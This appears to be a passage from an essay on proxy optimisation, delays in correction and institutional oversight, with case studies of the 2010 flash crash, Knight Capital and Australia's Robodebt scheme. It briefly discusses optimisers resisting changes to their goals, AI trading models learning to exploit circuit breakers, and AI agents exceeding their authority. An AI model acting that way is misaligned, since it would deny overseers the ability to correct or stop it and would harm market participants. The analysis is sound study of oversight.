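Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows why the condition about the floor matters, using an example with two attributes, happiness and beauty, where utility is their sum and both start at 2. A machine that maximises happiness alone drives beauty to its floor of 0, but happiness rises to about 4.25, so the world ends slightly better than it began. If both had started at 3, it would have ended worse. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, even though a proxy can surely do harm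 when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth replaces Theorem 2's condition with one called Actual Balance, which is easier to believe. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Pursuing the proxy to the end then leaves people worse off than when they started, but the loss is limited. That is enough for the argument about institutions, which depends only on an uncorrected error becoming serious.

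Naming every attribute would not solve the problem if the proxy weighted them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade one attribute against another at the wrong rate. In some states, no attribute can rise without another falling. If people value any of these states at η or less, optimizing some proxy of this kind will bring the world's value down to η or less. In their example, a restaurant agent counts both meals served and customer satisfaction but may still sacrifice satisfaction completely. They prove that such proxies exist but do not show that training is likely to produce them.

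Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer must supply to make a fixed goal safe to give an extremely capable agent. The designer has to identify safe outcomes, including alternatives in case the first ones are unattainable. If even the outcome most likely to be attainable has only a one-in-a-million chance, the minimum information required grows a million-fold. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of any other. This seems pessimistic now that models generalise well from limited instructions.

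But Marklund and colleagues make two points that favour revision. Once somebody has found a particular failure, a designer can usually patch the goal against it, as the makers of Schneier's vacuum cleaner could. A goal that contains very little information can still do some good if something limits how hard the agent pursues it.

### Resetting the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore let the person intervene. Every δ units of time, she reviews everything that has happened so far and then keeps the proxy, replaces it, or switches the machine off.

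This alone does not guarantee a gain. In the worst case, the machine increases a listed attribute by a tiny amount, ε, while reducing an omitted one by 1/ε. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, no review is early enough to prevent the loss. The most the person can guarantee is zero gain, by switching the machine off immediately (Proposition 3).

To derive further results, they assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise a listed one. An efficient recommender may still reduce diversity, but only if this increases revenue or engagement. Real systems do not always meet this assumption. For example, a program may delete a database by mistake without raising any listed attribute.

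The person must also list the right attributes. The model ranks them by sensitivity,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the extra utility from a small increase in attribute i divided by the resources it uses up. Suppose the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, and values them as U does when the others stay at their present levels. Then there is a neighbourhood around the current state in which any efficient gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility (Theorem 3). Within it, the machine moves resources from things that matter less at the margin to things that matter more. As the listed attributes become plentiful and the omitted ones scarce, the exchange stops being worthwhile.

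Proposition 4 adds time to the model. If the state changes at a rate below ε and reviews are δ apart, the state can move at most ε × δ between reviews. Utility is certain to improve if every state within that distance lies inside the safe neighbourhood. At each review, the person picks a new proxy for the new neighbourhood. A machine that works ten times as fast therefore needs reviews ten times as often. This turns Wiener's warning about mismatched time scales into a condition that one could in principle check.

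A machine that breaks this condition loses the guarantee, but it may still do good. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly acknowledge in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control may widen while existing safeguards still leave an adequate margin.

The paper considers another remedy, in which the machine keeps every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain (Proposition 2). If the person also reviews the goal regularly, each time listing the most and the least sensitive attribute, the process converges on the best feasible state (Proposition 5). But the machine would have to protect many attributes that nobody managed to write down, and the difficulty of writing them down was the original problem.

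### A recommender with a review after three weeks

This illustration uses the paper's recommender, with invented starting values and speeds. Utility (U) is the sum of the four attributes. Each attribute has a floor of 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Ad revenue starts at 2, engagement quality at 4, diversity at 4 and community well-being at 8, so U = 18. The squares are 4 + 16 + 16 + 64 = 100, so the resources are fully used. Under this limit, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value, so ad revenue has the highest sensitivity and is the right choice for designers who can list only one attribute.

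Suppose that gains in revenue reduce only well-being, and that the designers review the system after three weeks. If revenue rises by 1 unit a week, it reaches 5 by the review. Well-being is then √(100 − 25 − 16 − 16) = √43, or about 6.56, and U is about 19.6, so the incomplete goal has made things better. If revenue rises by 4 units a week, well-being reaches 0 on the eleventh day, with revenue at √68, or about 8.25. When the designers review the system ten days later, U is about 16.2, lower than at the start.

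| Ad revenue | Well-being | U | Reached at 1 unit a week | Reached at 4 units a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 18 | start | start |
| 5 | 6.56 | 19.56 | 3 weeks | 5.3 days |
| 5.83 | 5.83 | 19.66 (peak) | 3.8 weeks | 6.7 days |
| 8 | 2 | 18 | 6 weeks | 10.5 days |
| 8.25 | 0 | 16.25 | 6.2 weeks | 10.9 days |

Both systems have the same goal, with the same omission, and the same review date. But if the designers only want to avoid ending up worse off than at the start, they have six weeks to correct the slow system and ten and a half days to correct the fast one. The decline is also very uneven. In the fast system, U is still above 18 on the tenth day, drops below 18 half a day later, and loses another 1.75 in about ten more hours, because each further unit of revenue uses up more well-being as less of it remains.

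The illustration understates the harm the fast system could do, because it assumes that revenue stops rising once well-being is gone. If the system also used up engagement quality and diversity, revenue would reach 10 after two weeks, the other attributes would be at 0, and U would be 10. Listing all four attributes in the proxy would not be enough, because a proxy that gave ad revenue ten times the weight of each of the others would eventually bring U to about 12.8.

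The designers of the slow system were also lucky that the extra revenue did not come out of engagement quality. If it had, U would have been back at 18 after only two weeks, with revenue at 4 and quality at 2, and would have kept falling. Designers who do not know where the gains will come from can therefore count on less than two weeks to review the slow system, and less than three and a half days to review the fast one. If they review in time, they should change the proxy as different attributes become scarce. The best feasible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20.

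### When the correction itself comes late

In this model the person's decision takes effect as soon as she makes it. Engineers have long studied what happens when it does not. Let x be the size of an error, and suppose people push against it in proportion to what they see, which is the error as it was τ weeks ago:

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ)

Here k is the strength of the correction. A textbook result is that x settles at zero only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. Suppose k is 0.5 per week. With a delay of two weeks, kτ is 1. The correction overshoots, but each full cycle is less than a quarter as large as the one before, and the error soon dies away. With a delay of four weeks, kτ is 2. People keep correcting for four weeks after the error has gone, which creates an error in the opposite direction, and then they overcorrect that one. Each full cycle takes about 15 weeks and is nearly twice as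 large as the last.

Slow institutions can succeed by correcting gently in this equation because nothing except the correction moves x. If the error also grows by itself at a rate of g per week, the correction must be strong enough to keep up with the growth but gentle enough not to overshoot, and no value of k does both unless gτ is below 1. For example, if an error grows at a continuous rate of 50% a week, people whose information is two or more weeks old cannot control it with any correction of this kind. They would have to do something different, such as stopping the process altogether.

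Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, derives the π/2 condition for an institution that punishes people based on old information, then uses a simulation to test whether delay is still destabilising in a less idealised setting. In the simulation, 240 agents in six loosely connected communities repeatedly choose between loyal, moderate and radical behaviour. Radical behaviour benefits an agent most unless the institution punishes it. The institution computes an alarm level from all the agents' behaviour, but its readiness to punish depends on the alarm level a certain number of steps earlier.

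Itkin ran each setting 50 times for 500 steps, and counted a run as "runaway" if radicals exceeded 40% of the population at any point in the second half. The word is a little dramatic, because the average share of radicals over that half never exceeded 30%. These populations swing widely but do not explode. The share of runaway runs depended on the delay and on how the agents made decisions:

| Delay (steps) | Agents with fixed habits | Agents that react to the latest alarm | Agents that learn from punishment |
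|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents turn radical whenever the alarm looks low. By the time the institution responds, many have already turned, and heavy punishment drives them back until the alarm drops and the cycle restarts. Stability falls abruptly as the delay grows, with 90% of their runs stable at a delay of two steps but 62% runaway at three. Learning agents remember earlier punishments, so they do not turn radical every time the alarm looks low.

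It also helped when the institution raised the probability of punishment smoothly as the alarm rose, instead of switching abruptly from tolerance to punishment at a threshold. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, 16% of runs were runaway under the most gradual response and 64% under the most abrupt. In a separate experiment, the rate fell from 32% to 20% when the regulator could also learn, but with so few runs that difference could be chance.

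Itkin concludes that institutions should respond gradually, and that they should shorten their delays rather than try to make agents less adaptive. This is only partly reassuring for AI. The agents with fixed habits are stable because they ignore the institution, even when it punishes them. A recommender whose owner ignored the regulator would be stable in the same sense. The learning agents distinguish only 36 situations, whereas a current AI agent could work out how long the regulator takes and plan around it. The steps also do not correspond to any length of time, so the table cannot show whether a two-year court case is a short or long delay.

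### What a legislature or court lacks

The person in Proposition 4 is an unusually well-placed supervisor because she sees the whole state at once, can always change the goal, and has one consistent utility function. Real institutions fall short on all three, to varying degrees.

A court has the least information, because it depends on the cases people bring. A legislature can commission statistics and hold hearings, but the results describe the past. The delay before a correction therefore includes response time as well as the interval between reviews. If the recommender's designers needed eight weeks after their three-week review to decide and act, even the slow system would have used up all the well-being nearly five weeks before they stopped it.

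Neth's more basic objection is that the person must measure every attribute and know how much each one matters to choose the right proxy at each review. If she could do that, it isn't clear why she would need a proxy. Neth suggests pursuing the best proxy available, stopping when things seem to be getting worse overall, and trying a better one. This is less demanding because people need to know only the direction of change, and it resembles how Lindblom's officials muddle through. It does not guarantee an improvement, and people must still act promptly. In the illustration, U peaks and then falls back to 18 in about 15 days with the slow system and in less than four days with the fast one.

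Even the direction of correction can be hard to see. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026), a companion study of content moderation, simulates a regulator that relies on an error-prone classifier to label posts. The total usefulness of what the population produced stayed between 2.211 and 2.216 whatever kind of errors the classifier made. But when the classifier wrongly flagged many more acceptable posts, a measure of harm concentrated on users who connect separate communities rose from 0.039 to 0.088. Itkin designed that measure to detect this kind of harm, so the increase is not surprising, but it shows how a regulator who watches only the total can miss serious harm to a few people.

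A legislature comes closest to the model in its power to change the goal, since it can replace almost any rule. But it must first assemble a majority, often in two chambers, and someone must then translate the new law into instructions for a machine. A judge can sometimes order a company to stop within days, but generally cannot choose a new goal for its system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their solution also depends on the machine not hindering changes to its proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that strong optimisation favours resistance to control, because controls rule out some of the highest-scoring courses of action. Institutions can lose control even without such resistance. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that they may keep their formal authority but lose practical control if a system changes faster than the people in charge can understand it and act.

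In the model, all harm is also reversible. If well-being has fallen to 0, the person can list it in the next proxy and the machine will rebuild it. Utility depends only on the present state, so the weeks users spent in a miserable community don't lower it once the community has recovered. If harm could be permanent, some states would be impossible to return to, and choosing a better proxy at a review that came too late could not undo the harm.

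Inconsistent preferences weaken the guarantee more than any of these problems, because they leave no single quantity to improve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the question of how to combine several people's preferences to future work. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have a garden on their plot and review it every month by majority vote. They will replace it with the car park, then with the playground, and in the third month with the garden again. A majority will have approved each change, but no utility function can have risen all three times, because the plot is back where it started. More frequent reviews would only speed up this cycle.

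They could instead demand that every change raise each person's own utility. The safe neighbourhood would then be the overlap of everyone's neighbourhoods, which shrinks as their priorities diverge. If one member of the recommender's review board cared only about community well-being, the overlap would exclude any change that gave up some well-being for more revenue. Wicksell expected this stalemate from full unanimity. The guarantee works better on questions like Buchanan's school spending, where the majority usually has a consistent ranking. Reviews could then reliably improve the outcome by that ranking, but with no guarantee for the people who are outvoted.

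When the neighbours' preferences do form a cycle, the outcome depends on how quickly a decision is carried out and whether it can be undone. Suppose the car park requires felling an old oak. If building takes a year, the neighbours can vote again before anyone touches the tree. A machine that starts work within an hour of the vote will fell it the first time the car park wins, even though two of the three neighbours prefer the playground.

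## Automated trading: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

If a machine will act before anyone can reconsider, as with the neighbours' oak, people can still decide beforehand what should make it stop. Financial exchanges do this with circuit breakers, rules that halt an automated process when it crosses a set limit. Trading is probably the field in which institutions have adapted best to machine speed. The programs in the two accidents below were conventional algorithms that followed explicit instructions, not AI in the current sense, so these cases are relevant to the argument's claims about speed and correction but not to anything specific to AI.

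### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

In *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, Schapiro (2010) said that computers by then executed nearly all American share orders, the fastest in less than a thousandth of a second. She chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. On 6 May 2010 prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. The SEC investigated it jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* appeared in preliminary form on 18 May and in final form on 30 September.

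Share prices had already been falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. A mutual fund company wanted to protect itself against a further fall by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only on the CME, an exchange in Chicago. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts. This time it used a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

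Trading volume was usually a reasonable proxy for the market's ability to absorb the sales. That afternoon, however, high-frequency trading firms were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to each other. This raised the volume without adding buyers who meant to keep them, so the program sold faster as the market grew weaker. The crash went as follows, in New York time.

- **2:32 p.m.** The program starts selling.
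- **2:41 to 2:44.** The E-mini falls by about 3%.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price falls another 1.7%.
- **2:45:28.** After a last plunge that takes about half a second, the CME's computers automatically pause trading in the E-mini for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes. The price steadies and then climbs.
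- **2:45 to 3:00.** Many firms' programs stop trading individual shares. With hardly any buyers or sellers left, some shares change hands for a cent and others for $100,000.
- **About 3:00.** Most shares are back near their earlier prices.

The CME had designed its pause to interrupt a chain reaction among stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next one. The CME's computers pause trading when these orders would carry the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none (IFM 2011). That gave buyers five seconds to notice that the contract was cheap.

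The pause probably helped, since the recovery followed so promptly, but we can't know what would have happened without it. The mutual fund company's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the rest while the price was recovering. The CME cited this to argue that the program had not caused the crash. The later sales also suggest that the market could absorb the same selling once buyers had returned.

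The pause applied only to futures, and the worst prices for individual shares came after it. The whole stock market also had a circuit breaker, but according to Schapiro it required the Dow Jones index to fall by at least 10%, which never happened that day.

### Whose trades the exchanges cancelled

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% above or below the share's price at 2:40. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) counts over 20,000 such trades in more than 300 securities. The exchanges already had the power to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but they chose the 60% threshold only after the crash.

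Suppose a share stood at $40 at 2:40. An investor whose stop-loss order sold it at $15 got the share back, but one whose order sold it at $17 did not, and lost $23 in a few minutes on a share that was worth about $40 again by three o'clock. Schapiro reported an estimate that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders. She calculated that those investors would have lost over $200 million if each order had sold at 10% below the closing price. A presenter on Marketplace (2011) later told her of listeners whose stop-loss sales had also left them with huge tax bills.

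Cancelling more trades would have helped these sellers at the expense of the buyers. A firm that bought a share at $15 and immediately sold it at $35 thought it had made $20. When the exchanges cancelled the purchase but not the sale, the firm owed somebody a share and had to buy one at about $40. Traders told the investigators that not knowing which trades would stand discouraged them from buying in a crash, when buyers are most needed. The exchanges therefore adopted numerical thresholds for cancelling trades that September, so that traders would know in advance.

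### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Those thresholds were in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost control of one of its programs. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the failure. The program, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges, still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, but did not retest the function, and the resulting fault caused no harm for seven years.

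In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on Knight's servers but missed one of the eight. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg, so orders with that signal made the eighth server run the old function. Without a working counter, the server kept buying and selling shares for orders it had already filled. From 212 customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it. By then the firm held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million.

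An internal system at Knight detected the problem and, from 8:01 that morning, sent employees 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not set these up as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened. The technology team then tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

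Knight therefore spent nearly all of the response time working out what to do. The account that accumulated the shares had a limit of $2 million, but its positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount because Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, an automatic cap of $100 million would have stopped the trading in about 40 seconds, and the loss would have been about $7 million if it grew in proportion to the positions.

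The exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks. Under the new thresholds, when an accident affected 20 or more securities, they could cancel only trades priced at least 30% away from a reference price, and most of Knight's were much closer. The SEC found 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Everyone who traded with Knight at an ordinary price had good reason to think the deal was genuine. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Outside investors rescued it within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

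Knight's own shareholders bore most of the cost, so the harm fell mainly on the firm that could have prevented it. Some outside investors paid too much or received too little for their shares that morning, while others gained, and nobody corrected those trades.

### Two clocks

The automatic and the institutional responses to these accidents took very different lengths of time.

| Accident | Response | Time after the accident |
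|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Automatic pause in the E-mini | Under a second |
| Flash crash | Agreement to cancel extreme trades | Hours |
| Flash crash | First circuit breakers for single stocks | 5 weeks |
| Flash crash | Final staff report | Nearly 5 months |
| Flash crash | Market access rule in force | 14 months |
| Flash crash | First stocks under "limit up-limit down" | 35 months |
| Flash crash | All listed stocks under "limit up-limit down" | 4 years |
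| Flash crash | Arrest of a trader accused of contributing to it | Nearly 5 years |
| Knight | Faulty trading stopped | 45 minutes |
| Knight | SEC penalty of $12 million | 14 months |

The trader was Navinder Sarao, who worked from his parents' house in London. He later admitted misleading other traders by placing large orders he meant to cancel. Experts disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

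The slow institutions wrote rules in advance that machines could apply at once. The CME had chosen the range of acceptable prices and the length of the pause long before 6 May, so nobody had to decide anything that day. Unlike the regular reviews in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a circuit breaker responds to price movement rather than elapsed time. If a program pushes the price down ten times as fast, it triggers the halt in a tenth of the time.

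Writing the limits took several attempts. The first single-stock circuit breakers, introduced in June 2010, stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Within three months, Schapiro said that isolated freak trades could trigger them. Moise (2023) adds that they halted trading in large stocks too often and that trading restarted badly afterwards.

Their replacement, limit up-limit down, prevents the extreme trades themselves. Computers calculate each stock's average price over the previous five minutes and block trades more than a certain percentage above or below it. If the average is $40 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If sellers offer the stock at $38 while the best bid is lower, and this lasts 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes and restarts with an auction.

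The SEC approved the Limit Up-Limit Down plan as a pilot in 2012, and it became permanent in October 2019, according to MIAX's *PRIME Pilot Reports*. Its results are mixed. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, brief price swings were rarer than before any single-stock circuit breakers existed. But Moise and Flaherty found no fall in the number of cancelled trades compared with the first circuit breakers. Trading halted less often in large stocks and more often in smaller ones.

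A good rule can't prevent trading errors until someone builds it into the trading system. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders exceeding a preset limit. By August 2012, it had applied to Knight for more than a year. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule, and in March 2012 the chief executive had signed a certificate meant to confirm this. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. It corrected that mistake but did not check whether similar mistakes could happen in its other systems. The penalty in October 2013 was the SEC's first under the rule, according to Courthouse News.

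### August 2015 and March 2020

On the morning of 24 August 2015, fears about the Chinese economy sent American shares down sharply and set off 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of these products are funds that people buy and sell like shares. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of what it holds, because when the two diverge, traders buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. That morning, nearly half of the underlying shares opened late on the New York Stock Exchange. Traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and each halt stopped them from buying the ones that looked cheap. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, notes that 60% of the halts occurred while prices were rising from their lows, so most of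 the halts delayed the recovery.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that all follow the S&P 500. Trading in two of them never halted, and their spreads, the gaps between the best buying and selling prices, were about six times as wide as usual. Trading in the third halted twice, and between the halts its spread exceeded 250 times the average. The third fund must already have been in trouble to halt the first time, so the comparison cannot show how much of the damage the halts caused. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reported that fund providers and traders wanted the rules changed but disagreed about how. The exchanges later revised the procedure for restarting trading.

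March 2020 tested the market-wide circuit breaker, which by then stopped trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell by 7%. It had halted trading only once before, in 1997, but as the pandemic spread it did so on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. The law firm Sidley records that prices rose a little after each halt, but on the first three days they ended lower still, and on the fourth the index closed more than 5% down. These falls don't show that the halts failed, because investors had good reason to sell, unlike in 2010, when prices fell much further than the news justified. In 2020 a pause could only give investors time to think.

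A World Federation of Exchanges study of March 2020 found that traders held back just before trading halts, as Global Trading reports. A common worry is the opposite, that people who see a halt coming will rush to sell and so trigger it. The study also found that returns became steadier on average after the halts, according to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022). The federation represents the exchanges that operate these halts, so it has an interest in the result.

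### What trading has that other uses of AI lack

AI may make this arrangement harder to maintain. A circuit breaker halts trading no matter what kind of program moves the price, but a program that learns could learn its limits and profit by triggering it. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The risks of AI agents listed in FINRA's 2026 oversight report include acting without human approval, exceeding their authority, and reasoning in so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result.

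Computers can check a price thousands of times a second, and a violent movement in it is usually a sign of trouble. Price is still an incomplete signal, because most of Knight's mistaken trades moved prices too little to count as errors. A welfare office has no comparable number to monitor, and if it demands money that people do not owe, its receipts rise, which looks like success.

Exchanges can also stop all traders at once. The CME could do this alone for the E-mini because it traded nowhere else. Halting trading in shares was harder because, by Schapiro's count, more than 10 exchanges, 30 private trading venues and 200 brokers handled them. But all of these answered to the same regulator and could adopt a common halt. Nobody can halt every copy of an image generator that people have downloaded to their own computers. An AI agent may act through several companies' systems within a minute,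 and no company can pause the others' systems.

Trading leaves a record of who bought what, when and at what price, so on the evening of the crash the exchanges could identify 20,000 trades. But the records were scattered across so many venues that investigators needed almost five months to reconstruct the afternoon. By then the SEC had proposed a single audit trail, but the system didn't start collecting share orders until June 2020.

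Finally, the losses were in money, which others can repay, and an exchange can cancel a trade because it can reach the brokers on both sides. The exchanges still left thousands of investors uncompensated in 2010, although they knew the size of each loss to the cent. Undoing what an AI agent has done is often harder than cancelling a trade.

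## Robodebt: an automated welfare scheme and the courts

Unlike brokers, people on welfare who lose money to a faulty program often don't find out the same day and don't have lawyers. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a largely automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. Like the trading programs, the software was not AI in the current sense, since its calculations were no more complex than division.

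### How the scheme made a debt

Students and unemployed people on Australian benefits report their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits agency, which pays them less for a fortnight in which they earn more. The tax office separately records what each employer paid them over the financial year. For years the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had treated a mismatch between the two records as a reason to investigate. Each year its staff chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases, read the files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked the employers for details.

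Robodebt dropped most of this work. A royal commission, an Australian public inquiry with power to compel evidence, examined the scheme and reported in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the method. The department's computers divided the employer's figure equally among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. They then asked the recipient to explain any discrepancy online. If she did not reply or could not prove the average wrong, the department treated it as her actual earnings and billed her for the difference in benefit, often with a 10% penalty.

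Suppose Dana earns $1,300 a fortnight in a warehouse from July to December, and is then out of work until the end of June. For those last 13 fortnights she claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight, and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Under a simplified version of the rules, she could earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and would lose 50 cents for each dollar above that. Her employer tells the tax office only that it paid her $16,900 during the year. The calculation goes as follows:

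- average earnings: $16,900 ÷ 26 = $650 a fortnight;
- supposed overpayment: ($650 − $150) × 0.5 = $250 a fortnight;
- total for 13 fortnights: $3,250;
- total with the penalty: $3,575.

Dana owes nothing. Someone who had earned $650 every fortnight and concealed it would have the same annual income but would owe the $3,250. The scheme used average income as a proxy for fortnightly income, which was accurate only for people with steady pay. In 2014, around 53% of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods, according to Austaxpolicy.

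Dana could disprove the debt with payslips if she still had them. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme went back about five years, and some employers had since closed. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. Only about 40% of recipients had made contact in trials in 2015, so the department had reason to expect that it would bill most people based on averaged income alone. By 27 January 2017 it had done this to 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

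Deanna Amato's case shows that having a person make the decision did not help much. She earned $24,811 from a café in the 2011–12 financial year and qualified for Austudy, a benefit for older students, only from 21 March 2012. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) records that the department wrote to an address she had left in 2014. An officer left her a phone message on 27 February 2018. The next morning an officer left another, and 53 minutes later assessed her using her average income for the year, about $950 a fortnight. The department demanded $2,754 of the $2,882 in Austudy she had received that financial year. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), it then seized her tax refund, although she did not know about the debt. After she went to court, the department recalculated the debt at less than two dollars.

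The department had formerly reviewed 20,000 cases a year, but from September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week. The government planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years it examined, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, puts the total unlawfully claimed at $1.763 billion or more, from about 433,000 people. The government collected about $751 million of this from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower, at $1.751 billion and $746 million. Some of these people had been overpaid, but averaging their income could not prove it.

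### Five years of warnings

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme existed, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 ministers received a memorandum stating that the plan would need new legislation. By March the version going to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled officials at Social Services by telling them the scheme would not use averaging. The Cabinet committee had little chance of noticing, because the plan was one of 51 proposals from a single portfolio and committee members worked mostly from summaries.

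The public noticed the errors within about three months of the full launch. In December 2016 newspapers reported on people whose debts were plainly wrong, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister identifying averaging as a cause. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 and used the pause to improve how it dealt with recipients, but it kept the averaging.

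Meanwhile the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against the government, had begun an inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled him about the legal position. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme's rules correctly reflected the law, and the department resumed the scheme. For the next two years ministers used his report, which should have identified the error, to defend the scheme against anyone who said its rules did not reflect the law.

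The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, did better. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not establish a debt, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's count of similar cases. In 431 decisions the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt based on averaging. In another 114 it accepted the method without considering the relevant law.

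The department carried out these rulings for the individuals concerned and otherwise ignored them. The tribunal's first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the issue public, but the department never appealed. Carney told the Royal Commission that the department had usually "rapidly appealed" rulings that threatened a major policy (*Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt*, The New Daily, 2023). His term ended that September, and in 2018 he published his criticisms in a journal. His article, and a tribunal ruling that relied on it, led Social Services to consult an outside law firm. In August 2018 the firm sent a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, but nobody asked for a final version.

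Ending the scheme took litigation in the Federal Court, although the judges never had to decide a contested case. Early in 2019 a woman named Masterton challenged her debt there. Government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not support the debt, so the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case. The department also consulted the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who confirmed in September that averages alone could not prove a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop relying on them. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the government conceded Amato's case shortly before the hearing. On 27 November the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes the passage describing the conclusion that Amato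 owed a debt as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

The scheme ran for 52 months, and its central fault was public knowledge for 35 of them. It ended about two months after the Solicitor-General gave an opinion.

### Why the appeals did not add up

A successful appeal removed one debt but left in place the rule that had produced it. The 431 adverse decisions were about one for every thousand people billed. Most people never appealed, because appealing required understanding a calculation that the notice did not explain, and some paid instead.

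Precedent would normally make up for such small numbers. But lawyers could not cite first-tier tribunal decisions they had never seen, and those decisions did not bind the department in later cases, although the law required it to pay "due regard" to them. Only the department was a party to every case, so it was the only litigant that could see it was losing about four in five, and it had the most to lose by disclosing this.

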